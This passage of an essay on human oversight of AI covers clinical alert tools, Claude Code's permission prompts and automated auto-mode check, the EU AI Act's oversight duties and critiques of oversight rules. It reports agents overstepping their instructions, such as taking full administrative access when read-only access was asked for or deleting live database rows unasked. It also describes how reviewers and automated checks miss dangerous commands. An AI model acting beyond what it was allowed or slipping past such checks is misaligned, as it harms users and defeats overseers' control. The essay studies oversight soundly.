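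Some of the clinicians may also have had good reasons that the reviewers couldn't see, because the reviewers saw only the notes. The tool also relies on the notes, and it can fail to account for reasons recorded there. One clinician in the 2025 study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

These clinicians often failed to make full use of correct advice, which means they had a low *a* in the formula for joint accuracy. Requiring them to acknowledge the alert didn't solve this. A compulsory click interrupts the clinician, but a busy person can click without reading.

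The trial also introduced no extra incentives to use the tool. The typical visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, whereas in the 2025 study, visits took more than three minutes longer when clinicians had the tool. The two studies may have measured time differently, but clinicians in the trial may also have put less effort into the alerts. Penda could test this by randomly assigning some clinics to resume the coaching.

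### Does the tool teach clinicians or make them less skilled?

At the start of the 2025 study, in 45% of visits, clinicians with AI Consult got a red alert the first time the tool checked some part of their notes. By the end, this had fallen to 35%, while the rate stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group, where the alerts were hidden from clinicians. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. Red alerts also became less common for the patient's history alone, which clinicians usually record before they get any advice about diagnosis or treatment.

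Part of what the clinicians learned may have been how to avoid red alerts. A clinician who starts recording every patient's temperature will get fewer of them. Recording temperatures is a good habit, but it doesn't make a clinician better at recognising meningitis.

Evidence from colonoscopy points the other way. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look inside the bowel, partly for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can flag suspicious spots in the video. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the software was introduced, and in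 22.4% in the three months after.

A fall of that size could mean missed cancers, but the study can't show that the software caused it. The researchers didn't randomise anyone, and the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after the software became available may have differed from those who had one before. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling, meaning a loss of skill through reliance on AI. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* adds that it is uncertain whether changes in where doctors look or how well they concentrate could explain the drop.

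Colonoscopy software points out growths while doctors are still searching, so they may start to wait for it to find them. AI Consult comments only after clinicians have written down their own view, like the designs in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment that made people answer first. Clinicians practise first and then get feedback, which seems a better way to learn. But those who expect a red alert to catch their mistakes could still become less careful.

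The Nairobi and Polish results are compatible, because Korom and colleagues measured clinicians who still had the tool, while Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors working without it. Penda could fairly easily test its own clinicians without the tool. It could hide the alerts from a random selection of experienced users for a week while the checks kept running, and have doctors compare those users' notes with notes from clinicians who had never had the tool. Hiding alerts puts patients at some risk, so somebody would need to watch the hidden red alerts and step in when one looked urgent.

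## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Unlike at Penda, where a model checked clinicians' work, a model does the work in Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. Until recently, a person had to approve most of the model's steps.

Claude Code is a coding agent that carries out a programmer's typed requests on the programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes this as a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs help. If asked to fix a bug that keeps logging customers out, it might search the code, edit two files, run the tests, see one fail and try again.

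To run the tests, the agent sends a text command to the computer's shell. Shell commands can do almost anything the programmer could, including deleting files or changing a live database. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of these effects never appear in the finished code. A programmer who checked only the code wouldn't know if the agent had opened a file of passwords.

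Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users can still work much like this in what is now called Manual mode. The agent shows the proposed command and waits for the user to approve it, refuse it, or approve it and turn off the prompt for similar commands.

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent studies the code and writes a plan without editing anything. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that the user can then approve the plan, edit it, or tell the agent what to change and let it keep planning.

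### Approving prompts, rejecting plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of careless review by itself, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve 97 in 100 if that many were. But people's settings suggest that many had grown tired of answering prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than greater trust in the agent.

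Users can judge a plan more easily than a permission prompt. A plan describes how the agent intends to carry out the user's request, and the user knows whether they wanted the login page rewritten. A prompt shows a command, and the user has to work out what it will do to the files on that machine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files.

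Developers' accounts of their own habits fit this. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, though that may partly be because such commands are rarer.

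So people seem better able to judge what an agent is trying to do than the commands it uses to do it. Users also send plans back when they change their minds or remember a missing detail, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes, and Anthropic doesn't report how many bad plans they approve. Approving a plan also can't replace checking the actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a command. A user might rightly approve "Remove the old test data", and the agent could still remove the wrong folder. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers nonetheless tend to treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

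### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out how well people judge commands. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, its automated check, on the same commands.

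The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the check stopped 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the check stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers stopped only 6 that the check had allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
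| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the check, together they would have stopped 937 + 6 = 943, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the check stopped alone, and somebody would have had to answer every prompt in 1,053 sessions. The actual gain may be smaller, because people who know that a machine is also checking would probably read less carefully.

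A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first, as the committees and the model did in Shi and colleagues' experiment. Here, the testers' mistakes overlapped with the check's. Testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but would have stopped about 17 if they had been as good at spotting these as they were at spotting the rest. Perhaps those commands looked less alarming to both people and the model.

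Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

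Fatigue can't explain most of the failures. Testers who had barely started still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If everyone had kept rejecting 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands, less than a fifth of what the check stopped.

The main reason to doubt the 13.6% is that the testers weren't working on their own projects. Somebody looking after their own company's database has far more to lose and might read more carefully. But people also usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, which suggests that the habit isn't limited to paid testers. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so being careful with the code evidently doesn't make people careful with the prompts.

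Anthropic's test used only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The test didn't measure how often the check blocks harmless commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in an earlier trial on 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. Suppose 10 commands in 10,000 are dangerous. A person as attentive as the testers would answer 10,000 prompts and stop one or two of the dangerous commands. The check would stop about nine and wrongly block about 40 harmless commands, but for most of those the agent would only need to make a second attempt.

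Real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones. In the same earlier trial, the check let through about one in six of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, compared with one in nine of the planted commands. The check had improved by August, but Anthropic had also chosen planted commands that were clearly dangerous.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Claude took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. The figures also leave out sessions that the safety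 systems didn't flag.

### A second model reviews the actions

Auto mode began as an option in March 2026. In August, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan.

In auto mode, the agent reads files and edits those in the project folder mostly without review. A second model reviews most other actions before they run and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible, aimed outside the user's own systems or beyond what the user asked for. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The second model blocked the action because the role exceeded the request, a mismatch that a person who had already answered dozens of prompts that day could easily have missed.

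When the check blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users can also set limits in ordinary language, such as "wait until I review before deploying", but a firm guarantee requires a formal rule.

Claude Code's new default is close to what Horvitz proposed for LookOut in 1999. The old default prompted the user every time, however harmless the action. Claude Code now prompts only when the expected harm seems to justify an interruption, so like LookOut, it depends on how good its estimate is.

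Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers use). Its engineers concede that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who really does read every prompt. The advice is also hard to follow, because users have to notice that a change is high-stakes after hours in which nothing needed their attention. Auto mode's check reduces this problem by blocking production deployments by default, so the agent normally can't make one until the user specifically allows it.

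In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison accepts the case for the new default. He agrees that constant approvals don't make people behave safely, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the check, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would rather run agents where they can't reach any data or tools that could cause serious harm. That protection works even when both the user and the check miss a problem.

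### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Supervising machines that rarely fail was a problem for people long before AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer ran the process and a human operator took over when something went wrong. Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to people. Bainbridge argued that automating the easy parts of the job made the hard parts more difficult.

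One reason is that skills fade without use. An operator who has spent months watching a screen is out of practice, but has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and running it takes more skill than usual. Operators also need a sense of what the process has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get it, but an operator who has to step in suddenly must make decisions without it.

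Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Plants sometimes tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a programmer clicking "approve" for the fiftieth time can do so without noticing what they are approving.

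Ironically, a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it. Bainbridge thought nobody could check a fast computer's decisions one by one, and that the operator could only judge at some "meta-level" whether they seemed acceptable. A Claude Code user does roughly the same when reviewing a plan.

Bainbridge's argument partly supports auto mode. She reasoned that if people can't watch for rare faults, an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody must notice when the alarm stops working, and operators won't watch it closely once it has worked well for a long time. Her remedies included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, practice on simulators, and machines that fail obviously. She concluded that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment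 in operator training.

Programming is more forgiving than running a reactor in that a programmer can usually stop the agent, spend an hour working out what it has done, and restore an earlier version of the code. This doesn't help with a deleted database or a leaked password, so the argument applies most strongly to actions that can't be undone.

### Designing for the overseer's attention and skill

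Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They want companies to give the overseer's attention and skill as much importance as the agent's abilities, and they make six groups of proposals.

Some propose making users think before they approve. A product could ask users to record their own decision before seeing the agent's, or ask them a question at risky moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Mitchell and colleagues draw on Buçinca's experiment with photographs of meals, but it offers only modest support because the steps that forced people to think hardly changed their overall scores. Users also wouldn't tolerate a compulsory pause on every prompt, so this could work only for a few actions.

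Another group would ask for fewer and better decisions. The team would settle in advance what the agent may do alone, have software check anything that needs no judgement, and let the user review a finished piece of work as a single list of changes. For the software checks, Mitchell and colleagues cite only an anonymous online encyclopedia of coding patterns. For reviewing work in batches, they also cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three user studies of how people verify an agent's work. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), people in these studies found plain lists of the agent's actions cumbersome, and an interface designed to help them find errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy.

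Other evidence is somewhat better. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut task time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. This shows that well-placed checks can save time, but not that they catch dangerous actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected lists of code changes were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action without scrutiny, including destructive commands, though they may just be more careful people.

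Employers could also measure how well oversight is working. If someone approves requests faster and faster while their refusal rate stays the same, they may have stopped reading them. A stricter test is to plant known errors and count how many the overseer catches. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on airport security, where software adds images of fake threats to X-rays of passengers' bags. Anthropic's experiment similarly planted one command per tester. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate because operators would then stop trusting it. Planted commands could have a similar effect if people began to assume that every alarming prompt was a drill. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that employers would use the results for surveillance, or that staff would learn to do well on the measure without overseeing any better.

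To preserve skill, they recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, much as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators, and learn to recognise when their attention is slipping. They cite the Polish colonoscopy study as part of their evidence that skills fade, but that study couldn't show that the software caused the decline. They also cite no trial in which regular practice without an agent made programmers better at catching its mistakes.

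Breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts are better supported, with sources including laboratory research on rest and attention and the US rules that limit pilots' hours. The share that testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, which suggests that breaks could help with prompts as well. They would not help very much, though, because even fresh testers caught only 17%.

The last proposals are that an overseer should have the right expertise, shouldn't gain from approving the work, and shouldn't lose out by taking time over it. These follow from Sterz and colleagues' conditions and rest on the same conceptual argument. A large company could have one person request the code and another approve it, but someone who works alone does both and also profits from the code. About a third of the developers in Wu's survey answered as freelancers or independents.

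Mitchell and colleagues also fear that poor oversight could make the agents worse. If a company counts approvals as success when training a model, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the model may learn to write confident, oversimplified plans. The researchers infer this risk from how companies train models, and don't claim to have observed it in a coding agent.

### The case for automated review

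Supporters of automated review can argue that people still oversee an agent when they stop approving every step. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though they let it run more freely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that grew with experience. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Anthropic's researchers concluded that requiring approval of every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

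The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. People who approve each step can refuse at the prompt and have less need to interrupt, so interruptions should rise when the prompts go away. The rise also doesn't show what people were interrupting. Judging by Wu's survey, they were often correcting the agent's direction, which is useful but wouldn't necessarily stop a dangerous command.

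The testers' results are a better argument. Even at their freshest, people succeeded only 17% of the time, and a redesigned product would have to raise that to nearly 90% to match the automated check. None of the studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite shows an improvement close to that large. They could answer that the testers were using exactly the kind of prompt they object to, and that a better one might help far more. That is possible, but someone would need to test it.

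The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Mitchell and colleagues also want software to do the checks that need no judgement. They mainly object to the idea that better tools, or time to adapt, will be enough to make people supervise well. People learned to use search engines sensibly, but a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. A better interface can't by itself restore the attention of somebody who has been supervising for hours.

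Auto mode frees users to concentrate on the plan and the finished work, where they have more to contribute, but they may not use that freedom well. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents and found that they ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

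*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a middle course that several organisations now favour. People would review plans, change proposed actions and redirect the agent partway through a task, and the product would flag anything irreversible. The amount of oversight would depend on the task's length and on what could go wrong.

Under any such arrangement, the few prompts that remain matter more. When auto mode stops after repeated blocks and prompts the user, they face one of the hardest decisions of the session, possibly after an hour of work they haven't watched. They are in the position of Bainbridge's operator, who has to take over without knowing what the plant has been doing. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. They could also show what the check flagged and which part of the user's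 request the action was meant to serve. Anthropic already has a way to test this. It could plant the same dangerous commands in the old and new prompts, have developers work on copies of their own projects, and count how many of the commands they stop with each version.

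## The EU's legal duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act will soon require providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, list hiring, credit scoring, medicine and critical areas of education and public administration among the high-risk uses. A company that sells hiring software in the EU will therefore have less freedom in designing oversight than Anthropic, which can decide for itself how often Claude Code prompts a programmer for approval.

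The first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with an amendment called the AI Omnibus, which took effect six days before that deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, which EU safety laws already cover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

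### What the provider must build

The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. The European Commission's *Article 14* includes the text with the latest amendments.

Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed, including with "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The duty therefore covers how people interact with the system as well as the model itself. A hiring tool that scores applicants accurately could still break the law if the recruiter had no way to change its decisions.

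Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Under the third, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the product, such as a stop button, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second person review borderline applications.

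The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

The wording on automation bias is weak because it only requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the system. People can be aware of a tendency and still give in to it. On a literal reading, a warning on the screen might satisfy the requirement. The clause also leaves out under-reliance, which accounted for most of the shortfall in the eardrum experiment.

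Article 14's strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a street camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. The second check catches fewer errors when the same lookalikes fool both reviewers. For example, if each reviewer wrongly confirms 40% of false matches, both will confirm 16% of them if their mistakes are unrelated, but close to 40% if they make the same mistakes.

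The rule also has a large exception. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistaken match can do serious harm.

### What the employer owes

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's own duties. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements overlap with Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, but omit the condition that the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

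The employer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use of the tool and inform the provider and the authorities. It must tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Before using such a system on its own staff, it must tell them and their representatives.

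IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that organisations often treat an organisation chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who has the job but not whether they can do it. For example, a recruiter with two hours to review 1,000 applications has about seven seconds for each.

### A specification for one hiring tool

Imagine that this employer wants to interview 100 of the 1,000 applicants. It buys a tool that scores every application and recommends whom to invite. The specification could turn each item in Article 14's list into something a tester can check:

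| The overseer must be able to | Requirement for the tool | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand it and spot faults | Show what the score is based on, where the tool often errs, and how many men and women it recommends | Make a test copy that marks down career breaks, and count how many recruiters notice |
| Stay aware of automation bias | On a sample of applications, hide the score until the recruiter has decided | Plant wrong recommendations, and compare recruiters' accuracy with and without them |
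| Interpret the output | Explain next to the score what 70 means | Ask recruiters whether 70 is much better than 68 |
| Override or reverse it | Let recruiters add or remove any applicant, even after a rejection | Override 20 recommendations and check that every change reaches the final list |
| Stop it | Provide one button that stops scoring and holds unsent rejection emails | Press it halfway through a batch and count the emails that still go out |

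An engineer could run the last two tests in an afternoon. The others need recruiters, and for those Langer and colleagues describe a choice between checklists and experiments. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that a stop button exists and that somebody has told the overseer about over-reliance. This takes few resources, but it doesn't show whether the overseer catches any errors. An experiment would, but it takes expertise, the results may not carry over to another workplace, and the company may have to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt.

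The experiment also has to be fairly large. Suppose recruiters correct 33 of 60 planted errors, or 55%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 68%. If the break-even point is 45%, as in the earlier example of joint accuracy, the test couldn't rule out that the recruiters were making things worse.

Planted errors work best when everybody agrees on the right answer, such as when the tool has overlooked a required licence. Discrimination is harder to test this way because it is usually a pattern across many decisions. If 500 men and 500 women apply and the tool recommends 60 of the men and 40 of the women, a recruiter who reads 50 applications will see about three recommended men and two recommended women, a difference too small to reveal a pattern. The specification therefore includes the totals. They don't prove discrimination, since the applicants may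 differ, but the provider can investigate by changing only the details that reveal an applicant's gender and scoring the application again.

### The European standard is still a draft

Companies would rather follow a technical standard than guess what "effectively" means. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards for the AI Act. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

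Germany's standards body, DIN, published the draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 for public comment until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft is DIN's English version of a European text. It is written mainly for providers and for no particular sector, so it is unlikely to settle how many applications a recruiter can review in an hour.

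The contents list from DIN includes separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing a system to a safe state. It also lists sections on overloaded overseers, the independence of the people who check biometric matches, and testing for automation bias. The testing section could matter most, because if it requires providers to measure how often people accept wrong outputs, an on-screen warning won't be enough to comply.

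A draft standard can still change a lot. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that another AI Act standard, on quality management, drew 1,288 comments and failed its first vote. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced the publication of that standard's reference on 19 October 2026. This was almost nine months after the consultation on it closed. At the same pace, the oversight standard would be ready around July 2027, about five months before the duties for hiring tools apply.

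CEN and CENELEC (2025) had already adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up work on the standards. The people drafting them will decide much of what the law means in practice. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

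### Did professionals correct a discriminatory AI?

The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, has tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they received 100 units of money, turned it into 300 and chose how much to return to the lender.

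The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" versions used gender and nationality, along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" versions left out gender and nationality. (This doesn't guarantee fairness, because income, for example, can differ between men and women.)

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third saw grades from a fair AI and a third saw grades from a generic one. The grades came with a breakdown by characteristic. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the person they hired did more sums, or if the borrower they chose returned more money.

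| Group | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The overseers did not correct the generic AI's discrimination. Its bias towards men reversed their own preference for women. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

Automation bias can't be the main explanation, because the professionals mostly disregarded both AIs. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Somebody who followed the AI on one pair in ten and tossed a coin for the rest would choose that applicant equally often. But a small influence in the same direction on every decision adds up, which explains why EU Policy Lab (2024), a Commission team, could report that overseers "largely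 ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

The German professionals also tended to prefer German applicants, and the Italians preferred Italians. People agreed with an AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences, but those preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one. So the experiment gives no sign that AI made prejudiced people more prejudiced.

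Most people would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had, and correcting discrimination earned them nothing. This makes the experiment a harsh test of oversight, though many real recruiters face similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

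Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing human overrides as well as the AI. For the hiring tool, the employer could compare the final interview list with the tool's recommendations every month. If the recruiters overseeing the tool mostly removed women and added men, they would be the source of the bias.

### What people need when they oversee an AI grader

The workshops run by Faas and colleagues help explain why overseers struggle even when they want to do well. All 12 participants had grading experience, and the researchers told them that university rules required a person to check the AI's marks. Most slipped back into grading the answers themselves, and one said the layout of the answers had made them return to "old habits".

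Participants complained of extra work, boredom and uncertainty about what the AI was doing. Some also felt responsible for every mark. One said that "somebody should be responsible for the grade" and that it couldn't be the AI. This participant enjoyed the work more than the rest of the group because they looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly. Another, who checked tests with full marks, felt bad about taking points away. Looking for unfair fails was more pleasant, but an overseer who looks only for harsh marks will never correct generous ones.

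Participants drew up four requirements for overseers: a clear role, an understanding of the AI's abilities and reasoning, a meaningful contribution to make, and contact with other people. Some also wanted to talk to the AI as a colleague. Their paper designs sorted answers by the AI's confidence, grouped borderline cases together and included reminders to take breaks. One group added a penguin that danced when a student wrote a good answer. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other tutors. The researchers combined these ideas with theories of job design into 12 points for designers to consider, and warned that a human-like AI might make overseers less critical of it.

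Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark because it tempted people to regrade everything. Under one proposal, overseers could only ask the AI to regrade an answer. This might keep the overseer's role clear, but a hiring tool designed that way could violate Article 14, which requires that the overseer be able to override the output.

A similar design could show the recruiter with 1,000 applications the applicants just below the cut-off and those the tool was least sure about. It could also show a random sample of the rest, because the tool may be confident and wrong. Faas and colleagues studied how people experienced the task rather than how many errors they caught, so an employer would still need to test whether the design helps recruiters catch errors.

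### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that people can't provide the oversight lawmakers rely on. He examined 41 laws, court rulings and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

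Green's first objection is that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London believed facial recognition matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges frequently overrode risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm had recommended releasing. Green also cites one favourable case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

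The second objection is that a rule requiring oversight makes a bad system look safe. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for example, let judges use a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS in sentencing, partly because they could use their own discretion. It then upheld a man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and if it can, it is only as safe as the judge's ability to spot its mistakes.

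Human oversight also gives companies and officials somebody to blame when a system fails. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The chief said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to introduce the system.

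He wants government agencies to assume that oversight doesn't work until they have evidence that it does. Before using an algorithm, an agency would test it with ordinary people and then with the staff who will oversee it. It would publish the results and need approval from the public or an elected body. If the algorithm couldn't pass, the agency would have to improve it or do without it.

### Does requiring effective oversight answer him?

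Green wrote when the AI Act was still a proposal. Defenders of the final law can reasonably reply that Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, so a recruiter who approves everything in seven seconds doesn't satisfy it. They can add that the Act requires oversight in addition to meeting rules on data, accuracy and risk management, so oversight doesn't excuse a bad model, and that the duties fall on the provider and the employer, not on the individual recruiter.

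The evidence supports Green's doubts about whether people will manage to oversee AI effectively. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see how the AI had graded each characteristic, knew that the generic version used gender and nationality, and were free to override it. Those conditions cover much of Article 14's list, but they did not prevent the discrimination. However, the professionals had no special training or support, both of which Article 26 requires. At Penda, coaching and individual feedback led clinicians to resolve many more of the AI's red alerts. There the AI was checking the clinicians, but the result suggests that an employer's support can change how people respond to an AI.

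The reply also depends on somebody noticing when oversight is ineffective. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if auditors accept explanations made up afterwards. The law would then create the false sense of security that Green describes. A mandatory test with planted errors would make it much harder for ineffective oversight to pass as compliant. It would also protect the recruiter, because an employer whose own test showed that its staff catch half of the tool's mistakes would struggle to blame one of them for missing another.

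Green also objects that some uses of AI may be unjust even when every output is accurate, and that good oversight would only make them easier to defend. Testing can't answer that objection. In the simpler case of the hiring tool, if recruiters failed to correct its discrimination in a well-run test, Green would want the employer to fix the tool or stop using it. A defender of the Act should agree, because a high-risk system that people can't effectively oversee doesn't comply with Article 14.

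## ChatGPT's thumbs-up button and the flattering model of April 2025

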